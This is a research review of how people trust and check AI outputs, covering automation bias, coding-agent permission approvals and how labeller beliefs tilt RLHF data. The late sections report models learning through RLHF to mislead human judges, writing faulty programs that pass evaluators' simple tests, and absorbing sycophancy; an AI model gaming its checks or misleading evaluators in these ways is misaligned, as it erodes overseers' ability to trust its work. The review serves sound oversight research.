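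Seeing a mind in a model could even make a reviewer trust it less. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* argues that people dislike betrayal, and that a failure feels more like betrayal when the system seems able to make its own decisions.

### How conversation persuades people

The best evidence for the critics' argument comes from *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), in which people trusted an AI health assistant more when it was more conversational. The 477 participants were told they were testing a new assistant, which gave them false information. One of its false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to a university news article (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

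Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", a quick assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. The conversational manner weakened this assumption, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. This fits the idea that manner affects trust by changing what people think the machine is. However, the assumption combines doubts about judgement and emotion, so the result does not show which mattered. The researchers also varied the assistant's manner rather than people's beliefs about it, so the manner could have raised trust in some other way. And since the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment cannot show whether conversation made people worse at spotting errors or more willing to believe the assistant whether it was right or wrong.

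The researchers also tested ways of prompting people to check. One group saw a small warning icon, another had to click a button to verify the information before continuing, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and the icon alone did not reduce it. Nearly half of those who could choose to click did so. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so the group that had to click is a useful comparison.

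*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) included both true and false statements. In the study, 405 people in Poland saw four health claims presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post, and rated each claim's credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
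|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The ChatGPT format made false claims more credible without doing the same for true ones, so readers seemed to become worse at telling them apart. But the forum, where readers assume the writers are people, had a larger effect. So the conversational format might mislead readers whether or not they see a mind in a machine. The comparison is imperfect because the forum page also showed voting buttons and a username that suggested medical expertise. With only two true and two false claims, the result could also depend on which claims were used.

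Supporters of the argument can cite *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl et al., 2024), which found that people judged information more credible in a conversation than in static text. A sense of social presence, the feeling that someone is there, helped to explain the difference. But participants only watched or listened to the conversations, and sensing a social presence is different from believing that the model thinks or feels. A reviewer could have that sense while firmly holding the text-predictor view.

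A human-like manner can help people find errors if it carries information about them. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from an adviser called SAM, which was wrong half the time. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its voice was flat, rose and fell at random, or rose on whichever part of its advice was wrong. The robot's appearance made no detectable difference to trust or to how accurately students used the advice. Random inflection made SAM seem more human but did not help either. Students judged the advice better only when the rising tone marked the errors. The words "I'm not sure" in a language model's answer are a similar cue, but they will be less reliable than SAM's tone, which identified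 errors perfectly.

### From trust to checking

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people who trust a chatbot check its answers less. The study gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot said the Anopheles mosquito, which is a genus and not a single animal. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. All participants could ask the chatbot further questions or check other sources, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

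People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, as the argument predicts. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so checking may have affected trust as well as the other way round. Checking was largely a matter of habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The warm manner had no detectable effect on checking.

Even so, people who used the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but the estimated effect on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The table shows their estimates converted into odds. For trust and expected difficulty, it shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

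| | Odds of accepting a right answer | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| Question seems harder for the chatbot | × 0.21 | × 0.15 |

All three factors moved acceptance in the same direction for right and wrong answers, as a change in people's criterion for accepting answers would. The last row shows how strongly people relied on their own sense of where the chatbot would fail. They were much less likely to accept an answer if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, but this led them to reject nearly as many additional right answers as wrong ones. Warmth did not detectably reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

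Checking more non-AI websites did not improve accuracy, while consulting other AI tools did. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, so the result may not hold for simpler facts. Still, it shows that the argument also has to assume that the checks people skip would have found the errors.

Checking a system less can also be sensible if it is more accurate than its user. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. Those who trusted the system accepted more of its errors, but their accuracy also improved more with its help.

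The premise that seeing a mind raises trust is the weakest of the three. A friendly manner makes a chatbot seem more human, but in the six-country experiment it did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent, and perceived intelligence was the quality associated with taking advice in the quiz. There is stronger evidence that conversation makes false claims more credible, so a company might still want its reviewers to read plain text instead of friendly chat, even if this did not change their views about the model's mind.

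### Trust after a visible mistake

Research on automation suggests that people may trust an adviser more when it seems less like a person. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied how people judge human and automated aids in a visual detection task. Their work, and a 2007 review by Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann, led to the idea of a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect machines to work perfectly but know that humans make mistakes. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) explain in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* that trust in a machine should therefore start higher than trust in a person, and fall below it after an error.

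The critics expect reviewers who see the model as a person to trust its first few outputs more than reviewers who see it as a machine, while the schema predicts the opposite. The schema also predicts that reviewers who see a machine will lose trust faster after catching a mistake, while those who see a person will be more forgiving and may go on accepting errors.

In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022), participants did mental arithmetic or identified emotions in photographs of faces, with answers from a partner described as an AI, a person or a social robot. The partner was right 12 times in a row, then wrong 12 times, then right 12 times. People initially trusted the AI more than the person, and their trust in it fell more when the errors began. Trust in the robot was generally between the two.

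De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost human*, presented an adviser as a computer, an avatar or a human and gradually made it less reliable. People's trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were more uncertain. These differences largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in a human-like way. This suggests that a chatbot that responds well to a complaint might keep a reviewer's trust whatever the reviewer thinks it is.

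Later studies do not consistently support de Visser and colleagues' findings. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the experiment with 60 people learning foreign words and found little evidence that people kept trusting any of the four advisers as its accuracy fell. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues in which a mechanical-looking robot made errors during a task. People trusted it less if it had first chatted with them to build rapport. A chatbot also talks like a person but has no human body, so friendly conversation may lead people to expect more of it and then be disappointed by its mistakes.

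Rieger and colleagues found nearly the reverse of what the schema predicts. In three experiments, people assessed loans, simulated X-rays or chemical containers with advice from an AI, a conventional decision-support system or a human expert. In all three, they trusted the human most. In the X-ray task, average trust was 82.6 for the human and 65.7 for the AI. Half the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation. This generally lowered their trust, but they did not forgive the human more readily than the machines. The researchers note that, unlike earlier studies, they described the human as an expert. Differences in trust between people and machines may therefore depend partly on how competent each seems.

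The schema also combines two beliefs that can vary separately. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier work that distinguished high expectations of automation from an all-or-none belief that it works perfectly or not at all. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after errors. A reviewer could thus expect a model to be right 97% of the time and still lose little trust in it after a mistake.

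These predictions all assume that the reviewer notices the mistake. In mental arithmetic, 12 wrong answers in a row are hard to miss. In the population quiz, wrong advice looked just like right advice, and participants switched slightly more often in the second half (60%) than in the first (57%). A language model's errors may be more like those in the quiz than those in the arithmetic, so a reviewer could review many outputs in a row without losing trust.

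Reviewers can also lose trust in a model because of errors it did not make. Suppose a model is wrong 3% of the time, and a reviewer has the same catch rate (44%) and false-alarm rate (10%) as the experts who checked scores for teaching videos. In 100 outputs, the reviewer will correctly reject one or two and wrongly reject about ten. If nobody corrects them, they will think the model fails about 11% of the time. They might raise fewer false alarms as they learned that errors were rare, but they would need reliable feedback for that. Without it, a reviewer who expects machines to be perfect would become much more suspicious, mainly because of their own false alarms.

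## Automation bias and whether beliefs cause it

Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong answer that they would not have given working alone. They may do this because they believe the machine is reliable, in which case a more accurate mental model would help. But they might also do it because checking is tiring, or because an answer is hard to put out of mind once seen, and then changing their beliefs about the machine would make little difference.

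### Omission, commission and complacency

Research on automation bias grew out of studies of aircraft cockpits. In a 1999 paper, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice although other information contradicts it, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A lawyer who files a citation that a model invented has made an error of commission. If an AI code reviewer misses a security hole, and a programmer who would normally have spotted it misses it too, the programmer has made an error of omission.

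Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than necessary. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey for the finding that people monitor machines less well under a heavy workload, and least well when they trust the machine. A complacent reviewer makes no mistakes while the machine is right, so complacency can go unnoticed for a long time.

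To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how well people do without the machine, because they also make mistakes on their own, as the EduPanel experts did about meiosis.

### Belief, effort and anchoring

The belief explanation is that reviewers accept wrong answers because they overestimate how likely the model is to be right. The effort explanation is that they may judge the model accurately but find checking too much work. The anchoring explanation is that seeing the model's answer shifts their own judgment towards it, even if they doubt it. The reviewer's mental model is the cause only in the belief explanation.

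A rule derived by Bansal and colleagues shows how belief and effort can have the same result. Under the rule, a person accepts a model's answer if they think its chance of being right is above a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the person's chance of being right alone, λ is the effort of working alone and β is the penalty for a mistake. If a is 0.95, λ is 0.1 and β is 1, the threshold is 90%, so a reviewer who thinks the model is right 85% of the time will do the work themselves. They will start accepting the model's answers if they come to believe it is right 92% of the time, but also if they get tired and λ rises to 0.3, which lowers the threshold to 80%. Anyone who saw only that the reviewer had started to accept everything could not tell whether the reviewer's belief or effort had changed.

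This rule assumes that seeing the model's answer doesn't change the reviewer's own judgement, so it leaves out anchoring. The explanations make different predictions about what would reduce the number of errors reviewers accept.

| Change | Belief | Effort | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer comes to think the model less reliable | Fewer errors accepted | Little change | Little change |
| Checking gets easier, or mistakes cost more | Little change | Fewer errors accepted | Little change |
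| Reviewer answers before seeing the model's answer | Little change | Fewer, because the work is already done | Fewer errors accepted |

In practice the causes can combine. Someone who believes that a model is reliable has less reason to make the effort of checking it.

### Radiologists and false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the system credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

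| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences are larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably helped. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised that figure by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

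A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers judge 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

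Experience protected readers in both studies, but any of the explanations could account for this. Experts may have a lower opinion of AI, they can check a suggestion with less effort, and they have a firmer judgement of their own to compare it with.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, on errors of omission. Ten readers examined 60 mammography cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

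Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. When the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' gaze came to rest less often and for less time than without AI. Both measures fell by less than 7%, while the catch rate fell by almost half. The readers seem to have looked nearly as hard as they did without AI but concluded more often that nothing was wrong. This fits the idea that they took the lack of a flag as evidence of health, though averages could hide a failure to look at the cancer itself.

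Simple belief in the tool cannot explain everything the readers did. With AI, they cleared 39% of the cases in which the tool wrongly flagged a healthy woman, compared with 21% without it. If they had trusted all the tool's marks, they would have raised more false alarms in these cases. The tool gave each mark a score, and readers may have found a low score reassuring. On one normal mammogram with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without AI to two with it.

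Sánchez reviews two other experiments that test beliefs more directly. In one, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that people defer because of a special belief about machines. The physicians may still have deferred because they thought the adviser, human or machine, was competent.

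A randomised trial tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. They had presumably learned on the course that models make mistakes, so this general knowledge did not fully protect them. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

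Some evidence favours the effort explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to AI as its output became harder to check. However, hard-to-check advice is often on a subject the person knows little about, and they may then reasonably believe that the AI knows better. The review also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included the no-AI baseline missing from the mammogram experiment. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below that baseline.

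### Raters who corrected fewer errors

Shi and colleagues studied people much more like those who label data for AI companies. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters recruited from a pool of online workers who do AI tasks. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred.

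Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters could not see which one the model preferred or how confident it was. In a third condition, Gemini 3 Flash divided each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, and raters could edit those answers. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

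The researchers measured how often people were right on items that the model got wrong, and separately on items that it got right. If A is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, and H is the same for the group of raters, the two measures are:

q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0)

q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1)

For a yes-or-no question, q₀ is the catch rate and 1 − q₁ is the false-alarm rate. With more than two possible answers, people can reject the model's wrong answer and still give a different wrong one. The researchers judged whether the model was right on an item by the answer it gave when working alone.

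| | Right when the model was wrong (q₀) | Right when the model was right (q₁) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, measured against Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Working alone, measured against Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

(The values of q₁ are calculated from the other published figures.) Sonnet's help barely changed the raters' overall accuracy, but for every 1,000 items they gave about 56 fewer right answers where Sonnet was wrong and about 48 more where it was right. This would have made the raters less useful to a company that already had Sonnet's answers, because it needs people mainly to catch the model's errors.

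If we treat every item as a yes-or-no question, Gemini's subtasks barely changed sensitivity, from 0.41 to 0.45, but raised the criterion from 0.56 to 1.01. Sonnet's candidates raised the criterion from 0.53 to 0.90 and cut sensitivity from 0.37 to 0.15. Both kinds of help made people's answers agree with the model's more often, and the candidates also seem to have made people worse at telling its errors from its correct answers.

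Shi and colleagues caution that these are "observational condition comparisons, not identified causal effects". They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. In one dataset, only 11 people made the unassisted judgements. The raters in different conditions may therefore have differed in skill or care.

Even so, the results are relevant to why people accept errors. In some cases Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right. Among raters who chose a listed candidate in these cases, only 11% picked the right one in the deception dataset, and 16% in the dataset about users' preferences. These items were hard, but raters working alone did better on similar ones. The published figures imply that they were right on about 31% and 38% of the test items that Sonnet got wrong in these datasets.

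The arguments attached to the candidates are a more likely cause of the raters' choices than a belief that Sonnet is reliable or simple anchoring on the first answer they saw. Raters did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so that belief could not have guided their choice, and the order of the candidates was random. In one conversation, an assistant gave a user health information that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone recognised the deception. When arguing for "not deceptive", Sonnet called the assistant's statement "truthful", but it began its argument for the right answer with "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong answer. The wording may have revealed Sonnet's preference, which the researchers had tried to hide.

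Other examples the researchers selected point to different causes. In the conversation about gender, raters who worked alone took 22 to 50 seconds, while two assisted raters took 9 and 28, which suggests they saved effort. On a question about which of two replies a user preferred, all three assisted raters did more work than people working alone, spending 57 to 347 seconds compared with 27 to 80, but Gemini's subtasks still led them to the wrong reply.

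In another case, raters had to identify a Danish film director from clues about birth years. Gemini's final answer was correct, but its subtasks did not include it, so the raters never saw it and could not have deferred to it. Each rater built on a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they arrived at three different wrong directors. Anchoring on an early answer explains these errors better than deference does.

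In another example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager about the tips. People working alone correctly judged the report not deceptive, with confidence between 50% and 75%. All three people who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, with confidence between 25% and 50%. Shi and colleagues write that these raters "doubted and deferred anyway". In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on AI advice and likewise treat doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it as separate steps.

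### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A reviewer who cannot judge an output should be able to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to say they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions.

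In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied whether people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the last, Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI and with it | Answered correctly, without AI and with it |
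|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Without payment, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, so many of them must have given up a correct answer they knew or could have guessed.

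Effort is a poor explanation for why "I don't know" almost disappeared. A blank counted as declining to answer, and leaving one takes less work than copying the AI's answer. Effort may still explain why people didn't search their memories once they had an answer in front of them. When money was at stake, participants asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3) and gave more right answers.

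Beliefs explain this better. In Study 2, average confidence on a 0–100 scale rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it. Among paid participants, it rose from 38 to 74. Someone who is 74% sure of an answer should expect to gain nearly 5 cents by giving it, so answering made sense given their confidence. In fact, paid participants with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about 1 cent.

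Their confidence was also understandable. Participants in the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues expected an AI to beat them, and anyone who expects that should normally take its advice. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that are rarely described in online text. Someone with the text-predictor view might have guessed that a model trained on text would know little about the colour of a cartoon turtle. An accurate belief about how a model learns could therefore have helped people predict where it would fail. But this prediction would not hold for every model, since several newer ones often answered the same questions correctly.

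The experiments varied people's access to AI and their payment, but not their beliefs about AI. People reported their confidence after answering, so reading a fluent answer may have created the confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt that giving an answer had become easier, or read something so fluent that they didn't feel their usual doubt. Of these explanations, only trust clearly depends on what people believed about the AI beforehand.

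### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use coding agents often have to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

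Most requests are safe, so people can approve 97% of them without being careless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

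Testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They also worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to worry than people working on their own code. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity.

Users' beliefs about Claude can't easily explain why they respond differently to plans and permission requests, since the same product produces both. Effort is a more plausible explanation. A user can change the outcome by reading one plan before the work starts, whereas permission requests interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times. The comparison is limited, though, since people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have found a mistake.

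The decline over a session looks like complacency, and could result from either fatigue or learning. A tester who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row has good reason to think the next one is harmless too. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary harmless request and one imaginary dangerous one to the record, would put the chance of danger at 1 in 52. That belief was reasonable, but it gave testers less reason to read the command. Anyone who did read it would have had a good chance of seeing the danger, whatever they thought of the model. Some of the decline might also reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 requests had been approving them faster from the start.

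Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or switched off permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent act without approval throughout about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. The Decoder lists growing trust as one possible reason, alongside more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

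### How much beliefs can explain

People's beliefs about the nature of a model probably explain little of the harm that wrong advice does. Wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. The videos that Chen and colleagues showed changed how strongly people attributed minds to language models, but did not detectably change how often they agreed with one.

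Beliefs about how capable a model is seem to matter more. In the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. If beliefs caused all of this difference, a reviewer who lowered their rating by 50 points out of 100 would take its advice about 42% of the time instead of 58%. This estimate is rough because the quiz involved lay people and simple questions.

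The payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much depends on effort. Paying people for accuracy gave them no information about the AI, but it reduced the number of right answers they lost through having access to it. The loss fell from 18 percentage points to 16 in Study 2, from 17 to 11 in Study 3, and from 20 to 13 in Study 4, a reduction of between about a tenth and a third. Larger rewards might have reduced it further. Some of the improvement could also have come from changed beliefs, if payment made people reconsider whether the AI was likely to be right.

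That leaves belief and anchoring to explain at least two-thirds of the loss in these experiments. The raters who arrived at three different Danish directors are a clear example of anchoring, and Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict. But a reviewer who is confident in a wrong answer may have trusted the model from the start, or may have become confident by reading the answer. Only the initial trust is part of their mental model, and researchers cannot tell which happened from a confidence rating taken afterwards. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few measured whether people had doubted the answer.

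The share of errors caused by wrong beliefs probably differs between jobs. Someone answering an obscure question has little to go on except their opinion of the model, so a wrong belief can cause most of their errors. Someone approving shell commands has the evidence on the screen, and a more accurate belief about the agent would help only if it made them read the fiftieth request. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammogram study, suggested measures that address different causes: showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission, so reviewers can make fewer of these errors without learning more about the machine.

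## How labellers' beliefs about a model change preference data

When a labeller (a rater who records preference labels) makes a mistake, the model may learn it. The damage depends largely on whether other labellers make the same mistake.

### From a label to a training signal

Developers who use RLHF usually train the reward model on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Each output has a score, r, and the chance that a labeller prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

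P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If labellers choose A 80% of the time, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by 1.39. If every labeller also accidentally picks the output they didn't mean to in 10% of comparisons, A wins only 74% of the time and its lead shrinks to 1.05. In a small sample, these accidents might even put B ahead. With many labels, they average out enough that A reliably comes first, but its lead stays near 1.05.

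Mistakes that labellers share do not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which some of the labels are biased in the same direction. The paper is about strain among raters who read distressing material, and it offers a hypothesis without data, but its algebra applies equally to a shared belief. Suppose two outputs, A and B, are equally good, and a fifth of the labels come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose B. B then wins 53% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than A. More labels would make this estimate more precise but would not move it towards the correct difference of zero.

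The next stage of training can enlarge this tilt. Developers train the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, a lead of Δr in B's score multiplies the odds of B relative to A by e^(Δr/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. A model that used to produce A and B equally often would now produce B in 77% of the cases where it produced either, so a tilt of 3 percentage points in the labels would become a tilt of 27 points in the output. Real training only approximates this ideal, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

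Developers might not notice the bias in their data. Labellers who share an employer, instructions and training may make similar judgements for reasons unrelated to the outputs. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, and provide only as much information as 48 independent people. The standard error on the 53% figure would then be about 7 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from 50%. Checking how well labellers agree with each other wouldn't reveal the problem, because a shared belief makes them agree more.

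### Shared mistakes that models have learned

One such mistake is to trust confident writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the text sounded authoritative. They marked more factual errors in the unsure texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

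A separate group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the text seemed. Good texts may also sound more assertive, so the correlation does not prove that tone raised the ratings. Still, a model trained on these ratings could probably improve its score by sounding more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models' training differed in other ways.

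In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of the same model before and after RLHF. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on ratings of similar answers and one based on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes to judge each program. None of them knew which outputs came from the trained model.

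RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often and caught fewer of their errors.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar answers | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

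The catch rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people misjudged the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The programming result shows how people's checking habits can create a weakness in a model. In a pilot study, people tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one. When the researchers rewarded correct programs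 instead, the model misled people far less.

Training also removed a warning sign that someone with the text-predictor view would look for. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and readers noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. A belief that helps labellers catch errors in one version of a model may therefore help less with the next, partly because their own labels helped train it.

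These models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the judges worked under time limits. Later work has focused on explaining the mechanism. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues that shows how labellers' preference for answers that endorse the user's opinion can enter the reward model and grow during optimisation. Sharma and colleagues had already found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

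### The belief-based preference model

Confident prose and passed tests are features of the output. A labeller's beliefs about the model could also tilt the labels, and Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, put these beliefs into the formula itself. They consider an agent that acts in steps, such as a self-driving car. A labeller watches two clips of its behaviour and chooses the better one, with probability

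P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(S₁ − S₂))

S is the labeller's score for a clip, and α measures how closely their choices follow the scores. Researchers have proposed several definitions of S, including these three:

Partial return: S = Σ γ^t r_t

Regret: S = Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t)

Belief-based: S = Σ γ^t A^π_belief(s_t, a_t)

At step t the agent is in situation s_t, takes action a_t and receives reward r_t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The advantage A^π(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows π, minus what it can expect if it follows π from the start.

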